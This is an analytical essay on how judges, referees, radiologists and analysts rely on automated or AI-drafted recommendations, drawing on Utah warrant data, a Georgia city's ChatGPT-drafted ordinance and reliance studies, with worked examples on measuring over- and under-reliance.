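Utah's electronic search warrants are closer to a draft ruling than a score is, since a score leaves the official to write the decision. A police officer chooses a template with standard wording, adds the facts of the case and submits a sworn statement. The judge on duty either approves the request, which produces a mostly prefilled warrant, or refuses it and gives a reason.

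De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, examined 33,465 warrant applications from 2017 to 2020. Judges approved 93 percent on first submission and 98 percent eventually, excluding those that officers withdrew. The median approval took 2 minutes 50 seconds, and one approval in ten took less than a minute. The median refusal took 6 minutes 54 seconds.

The approval rate alone is as uninformative as the referees' 95 percent. Officers want judges to sign their warrants, so they may seldom submit weak applications, and de Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how many applications should have been rejected. Differences between judges are more informative. Some approved nearly every application, while others in the same district approved fewer than 80 percent. Judges take turns on duty, so they probably see a similar mix of cases. If so, two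 judges with such different rates would disagree on at least a fifth of applications, although some of the extreme rates may come from judges who reviewed only a few.

The timings are better evidence of how closely judges read. Across all approved warrants, the length of the officer's statement barely correlated with review time (0.07). After the researchers accounted for other factors, an extra 600 words added about a minute, though the average adult reads only 238 words a minute. The researchers conclude that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the approved applications. Drunk-driving cases, which use much of the same wording each time, don't explain this, because the median approval without them still took only 3 minutes 11 seconds.

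Utah's judiciary disputes the study. According to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), the judiciary had told the researchers about errors in the data almost a year before publication, and its own figures put the average review at about 12 minutes. Even if that average is right, half of all reviews could take about three minutes or less, because a few very long reviews raise an average but hardly affect a median. The researchers' own average was 9 minutes, even after they removed 17 extreme cases.

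Quick approval isn't necessarily evidence of anchoring. A judge might stop reading because the prepared warrant makes approval seem normal, or because most earlier applications were sound. Either way, the judge will miss any mistakes in the unread part. De Figueiredo and colleagues read a random sample of approved applications and found that some had important errors the judge had missed.

Refusals probably take longer partly because judges have to give a reason, and partly because doubtful applications need more thought. The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) reported that some groups wanted Utah to make judges explain approvals in writing as well. This would bring the effort of approving closer to that of refusing, unless the software began to prefill the explanation too.

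A case from Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people, shows how mistakes in a finished text can get past the people who approve it. According to Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), city manager Lee Spell gave ChatGPT another county's proposed rules for data centres in December 2025 and asked for a Kingsland version. ChatGPT produced the draft in less than a minute. The council passed the ordinance 3–0 within three months, and before the vote one member praised the work without knowing who had done it.

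Downing (2026), in *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*, reports that the ordinance referred to a zoning district the city apparently doesn't have. The water superintendent didn't recognise one of the fees in it and called another a mistake. The council later rescinded the ordinance.

Kingsland passed another policy, on discrimination, four days after ChatGPT wrote it and changed only the contact details, according to the AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026). Spell said that people review every ordinance, and that the city uses ChatGPT's text as written if it needs no editing. We can't tell from an unchanged text whether anyone reviewed it carefully or at all.

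The case can't show that the draft anchored anyone. Someone who adapted the other county's rules by hand might have made the same mistakes, and no such version exists for comparison. Kingsland also may not be typical. The reporter had asked more than 120 local governments for their chatbot records, and only Kingsland handed over a complete chat history.

### Information, effort and blame

The four groups of officials differed in what they knew apart from the proposal and in what they had to do to reject it.

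| Officials | Their own information | What rejecting a proposal required | How often they rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny call workers | The call and the full records | A supervisor's approval | 34% of "mandatory" labels |
| Kentucky bail judges | Facts an officer gave by phone | A few words | Roughly half of lenient recommendations |
| Mid-Atlantic bail judges | A written report | No particular reason | 18% of recommendations |
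| Utah warrant judges | The officer's sworn statement | A stated reason | About 7% of first submissions |

The effort of rejecting a proposal doesn't alone explain these rates. Call workers who needed a supervisor's approval rejected more proposals than mid-Atlantic judges who were free to override for any reason. How much officials knew fits the pattern a little better, since the Utah judges heard only the police's side and rejected the fewest. But the proposals also differed. Utah's officers wrote applications they expected judges to approve, while Kentucky's legislature recommended far more leniency than judges were used to giving. Four cases are too few to separate these influences.

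Fear of blame may also affect whether officials follow recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the number of defendants who missed court or were arrested again changed little. Anchoring can't easily explain this, because the recommendations looked the same before and after the election. A judge who releases someone against a recommendation can easily be blamed if that person commits a crime, but no one can prove that detaining a particular defendant was unnecessary.

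Utah's warrant judges risk little by approving a warrant. They seldom learn whether a search found anything. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite an older study of 7,500 criminal cases in which challenges to physical evidence succeeded in fewer than 1 percent of them. But if a judge refuses a warrant, the officer finds out at once, and the two will probably have to work together again.

Nevada's referees hear the appeals themselves, so they have more information of their own than Utah's judges. But fear of blame could still lead them to accept the draft. A referee can partly blame the tool for a mistake that was already in the draft, but not for one they introduced by changing it. If supervisors check only the rulings that differ from the drafts, signing is safer even for a referee who thinks the draft is wrong. An agency could reduce this pressure by checking a random sample of unchanged rulings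 just as closely.

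## Telling justified reliance from excessive reliance

An agency can check the rulings that referees signed without changing the draft to find out how many contain mistakes, but this won't show whether the referees relied on the drafts too much. To judge that, it also needs to know how often the drafts are right, how often the referees would be right without them, and whether anything in each file could have shown which was right, the draft or the referee's own judgment.

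### One hundred appeals

Suppose the correct decision in each of 100 appeals is either to grant or to refuse benefits. The drafts are right in 85 of them, and the referee alone would be right in 70. Their errors are independent, so multiplying the shares gives the sizes of four groups.

| | Draft right | Draft wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Referee right | 59.5 | 10.5 |
| Referee wrong | 25.5 | 4.5 |

Each appeal has only two possible outcomes, so the referee and the draft agree when both are right or both are wrong, and they disagree on the other 36 appeals. A referee who signs every draft gives up their own opinion in all 36, which corrects a mistake in 25.5 of them and creates one in 10.5. This referee gets 85 appeals right, 15 more than without the drafts, but a researcher who looked only at the 10.5 would see someone abandoning correct judgments for a machine's errors.

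A referee who always knew whether to trust the draft or their own opinion would be right in 95.5% of cases. They would still be wrong in the other 4.5%, where the draft matches their own mistaken opinion and they have no reason to question it.

Overriding drafts therefore has room to help, but it can easily do harm:

correct rulings = 85 + correct overrides − wrong overrides

The referee disagrees with 10.5 wrong drafts and 25.5 right ones. To do as well as accepting every draft, they have to be 2.4 times as likely to override a wrong draft as a right one among these. If they override 60 percent of the wrong drafts and 20 percent of the right ones, they make 86.2 correct rulings. If they override 60 and 30 percent, they catch just as many errors but make only 83.7 correct rulings. Tossing a coin over each disagreement would give 77.5.

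In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) worked out how accurate a reviewer can be for a given number of overrides in yes-or-no decisions. If 85 of 100 drafts are correct, a reviewer who overrides more than 30 must do worse than the drafts, because at most 15 of those overrides can be corrections. A reviewer who overrides exactly 15 could get all 100 decisions right by catching every error, or only 70 by overriding 15 correct drafts. Reviewers who can't tell right drafts from wrong ones can't expect to improve on the drafts, however many they override.

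Collins suspects that if the AI in the time-pressure experiment had really been 85 percent accurate, as participants were told, the problem would have been that they relied on it too little. The example supports him as long as reviewers can't recognise the AI's mistakes. If they can, signing every draft results in up to 10.5 fewer correct rulings.

### Switching to right advice and resisting wrong advice

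Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure reliance with two rates. Both require the person to answer before seeing the advice:

switching rate = times the person switched to right advice / times they started wrong and the advice was right

keeping rate = times the person kept a right answer / times they started right and the advice was wrong

They call these relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. The rates leave out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because there nobody can tell following from deciding alone. In the 100 appeals, and assuming the referee never changes an answer that matches the draft:

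correct rulings = 59.5 + 25.5 × switching rate + 10.5 × keeping rate

Signing everything means a switching rate of 100 percent and a keeping rate of 0. Ignoring the drafts means the reverse.

Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, before and after seeing a program's verdict. The researchers chose the reviews so that half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants who saw only the verdict switched from a wrong answer to right advice 29.6 percent of the time, and kept a right answer against wrong advice 71.9 percent of the time. The other 28.1 percent of the time, they gave up a right answer for wrong advice, so they switched to wrong advice almost as often as to right advice. Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9 percent as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but participants seem to have been reluctant to change their minds whether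 the advice was right or wrong.

A second group also saw which words had influenced the program. Its switching rate was 38.9 percent and its keeping rate 69.5 percent, so they followed right advice somewhat more often than wrong advice. But the rise in the switching rate only just reached significance, and other studies of explanations are less encouraging. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations made people follow the AI more, but not more selectively. People overrode wrong advice 40 percent of the time without explanations and 38 percent with them.

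The two rates can also move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised the switching rate and lowered the keeping rate. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the advice is right. In the 100 appeals, raising the switching rate by ten percentage points and lowering the keeping rate by ten would add 1.5 correct rulings. If the drafts were right in only 60 appeals, the same change would lead to one fewer correct ruling.

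### Relying too much or on the wrong drafts

Researchers usually define appropriate reliance as following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this definition leads to contradictions. If people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little. Yet in several such experiments, most mistakes came from accepting wrong advice, which looks like relying on it too much.

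Guo and colleagues separate how much people rely on the AI from how well they choose when to rely on it. They measure reliance as how often the final decision follows the AI when the reviewer and the AI disagree. The appropriate level is that of an ideal reviewer who has the same information and always picks the answer more likely to be right, and anything above that level is excessive.

The appropriate level of reliance depends on what the reviewer can learn from the file. If nothing in it helps the reviewer judge who is right, the ideal reviewer accepts the draft in all 36 disagreements, because it is right in 25.5 of them. The 10.5 resulting errors are not excessive reliance. If a careful reader can always find the answer in the file, the ideal reviewer accepts only the 25.5 correct drafts.

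Suppose the file does reveal the answer, and a referee follows the draft in 30 of the 36 disagreements. Even with perfect choices, following 30 means accepting at least 4.5 wrong drafts, so the best possible score at this level is 91. In fact, the referee accepts 7.5 wrong drafts and overrides three correct ones, and scores 85. The shortfall from 95.5 has two parts:

reliance loss = best possible score − best possible score at the referee's reliance level = 95.5 − 91 = 4.5

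discrimination loss = best possible score at that level − actual score = 91 − 85 = 6

Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the most that combining the referee's judgment with the drafts could add, here 10.5, which gives 43 and 57 percent. Another referee who followed exactly 25.5 drafts but picked them at random would have no reliance loss, yet would score only 80.6, less than someone who signs every draft unread.

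The two losses need different remedies. A warning to trust the drafts less could reduce the first loss, but the second referee needs to know which kinds of appeal the drafts get wrong.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission test questions with an AI's help. The participants relied on the AI more than was ideal, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Accepting its advice on the wrong questions reduced it far more (the discrimination loss). The main estimates were calculated as if the observed data were the full truth about each question, which exaggerates what an ideal reviewer could achieve and so inflates the discrimination loss. A more cautious method led to the same conclusions.

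In a second experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal reviewer would have gained little accuracy by adding their opinions to the AI's. A study like that can show people relying too little on the AI, but it gives them hardly any chance to improve on it.

### Mistakes that cost different amounts

So far every wrong ruling has counted the same. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a Microsoft trial that shows why the differences between them matter. Security analysts sorted 25 emails that employees had reported as suspicious. Some analysts saw a Microsoft AI agent's verdicts, including errors the researchers had planted, and others worked without the agent.

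When the agent correctly labeled an email harmless, 86 percent of analysts who saw its verdict also judged the email harmless, compared with 65 percent of those without the agent. When it wrongly labeled a malicious email harmless, 46 percent of those who saw the verdict missed the threat, compared with 17 percent of those without the agent. The same willingness to accept the agent's verdicts produced both differences.

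Each analyst saw 19 correct "harmless" verdicts and one wrong one, so seeing the verdicts prevented an average of about four false alarms per analyst and caused 0.29 missed threats. The verdicts therefore did more good than harm unless a missed threat is at least 14 times as bad as a false alarm. The trial's bonus scheme counted it as four times as bad, but a company might put the ratio much higher if a missed threat would mean losing its customer data.

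An agency has to decide how bad each kind of error is before it can say whether its referees rely on drafts too much. If wrongly refusing benefits is three times as bad as wrongly granting them, a referee should override any draft refusal that has more than a 25 percent chance of being wrong. Referees who follow this rule will override many correct refusals and get fewer rulings right than if they overrode only the refusals that were probably wrong, but they will do less harm.

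### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), the radiology study described in The Atlantic, is the most detailed attempt to find out what experts do wrong when given good suggestions. In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays, and the researchers varied whether they also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, both or neither. Most of the medical conditions involved have no definitive test, so the judgments of five experienced chest specialists served as the correct answers.

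The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18 percent closer to the AI's on average, but didn't improve their accuracy. Accuracy rose when the AI gave a confident prediction that a disease was absent and fell when its prediction was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out. The clinical history, which the AI lacked, improved the radiologists' accuracy slightly.

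Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how the radiologists combined the evidence. In simplified form:

final log-odds = 0.26 × evidence from the AI + 0.88 × log-odds from own reading

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that the disease is present to the chance that it is absent. An ideal reasoner would give both terms a weight of 1, but the radiologists gave the AI about a quarter of that.

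This mistake alone can't explain the harm, because someone who moves too little in the right direction still ends up better off. The radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Suppose 10 percent of patients have a disease, a radiologist who notices a faint shadow puts the chance at 40 percent, and the AI's estimate is 30 percent. Treated as separate evidence, the AI's estimate seems to support the disease because it is well above 10 percent, and under the model the radiologist goes up to about 50 percent. But the AI probably detected the same shadow and gave it less weight, which may be a reason to go below 40.

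Telling these radiologists to trust the AI more would correct their tendency to give it too little weight, but could worsen their tendency to count the same evidence twice. Referees may also double-count evidence. For example, a referee who has already found an unreported payslip may become more confident after reading a draft that cites it, even though the citation adds no new evidence.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most X-rays should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its estimate. This may not apply to written drafts, because the AI gave a probability without reasons and the researchers doubt that their advice carries over to generative AI.

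Shared evidence also limits what review can achieve in the 100 appeals. If the referee and the draft were both wrong in 10 cases instead of 4.5, always choosing the better answer would give 90 correct rulings instead of 95.5. By contrast, the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which people and AI systems made systematically different errors, and their combined answers were more accurate than either alone.

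### People with AI compared with either alone

If reviewers could reliably tell good suggestions from bad, people working with an AI would usually outperform both people alone and the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this with 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

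The outcome depended on who was better to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
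| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

If the person's and the AI's errors were independent, always choosing correctly between their answers would have given 88 percent accuracy on the reviews and 95 percent on the birds. People came close to this on the birds but fell far short on the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust an AI on it. Their comparison is a little harsh, because they use the better of the person's and the AI's solo scores, chosen after the fact, and some of those scores will have been high by luck. The comparison also can't show whether people fell short by relying on the AI too much or too little.

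Stronger models have not changed the pattern. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search for, read and summarise experiments with generative AI, and pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. All the experiments had passed peer review, which takes time, so few can have used the newest models. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand.

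The second figure comes from only 171 results because most of the experiments never measured how the AI performed alone. Without that measurement, an experiment can show that AI helps people, but not whether they should have accepted more of its answers. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although this could be due to other differences between the experiments.

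Better drafts also leave less for a reviewer to add. If the drafts in the example were right in 95 appeals and the referee still in 70, the referee would disagree with 28.5 correct drafts and only 3.5 wrong ones. To break even, the referee would have to be about eight times as likely to override a wrong draft as a right one in those disagreements, up from 2.4 times. If an agency upgrades its tool but keeps the same review process, its referees could start making the rulings worse.

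### Judgment calls with no right answer

All of these measures require someone to know the right answer, but many appeals depend on questions that have none. Two competent referees may disagree about whether a claimant's excuse for missing a deadline was good enough, and no later event will show who was right. A panel of experts, like the one that judged the X-rays, can settle a question on which experts mostly agree, but on an evenly balanced question its verdict is only the more popular of the defensible opinions.

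What researchers can still measure is how far a randomly chosen suggestion decides the outcome, as in the trial with data analysts:

influence = share who grant when the draft says grant − share who grant when it says refuse

Suppose referees grant benefits in 80 percent of balanced cases when the draft favours granting and 30 percent when it favours refusal. The draft's influence is the difference, 50 percentage points. If no referee reacts against a draft by doing the opposite, the draft determines the outcome in half of the cases, and in the other half the referees would rule the same way whichever outcome the draft favoured. For the analysts, the influence was 72 points.

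Neither ruling is wrong, so no single figure marks where influence becomes excessive. But the law gives the decision to the referee, and an influence of 50 percentage points means that half of these claimants are getting the tool's decision, signed by the referee.

Drafts could, however, make the system fairer. Without them, the outcome of a balanced case depends on which referee the claimant gets, and a tool that treats like cases alike would reduce that variation. An inconsistent tool would not have this benefit. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research in which AI advice swayed people's moral judgments even though it was inconsistent. An agency can check for inconsistency by generating several drafts from the same file. If some grant benefits and others refuse them, the outcome for a claimant whose referee follows the draft depends on chance.

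Most appeals mix both kinds of question. There is a right answer to whether the claimant phoned the office, so an agency can count how often referees accept a draft that gets it wrong. There may be no right answer to whether the call was enough notice. To measure the draft's influence on that question, the agency would have to vary the position the draft takes, perhaps on closed files where no claimant's benefits are at stake.
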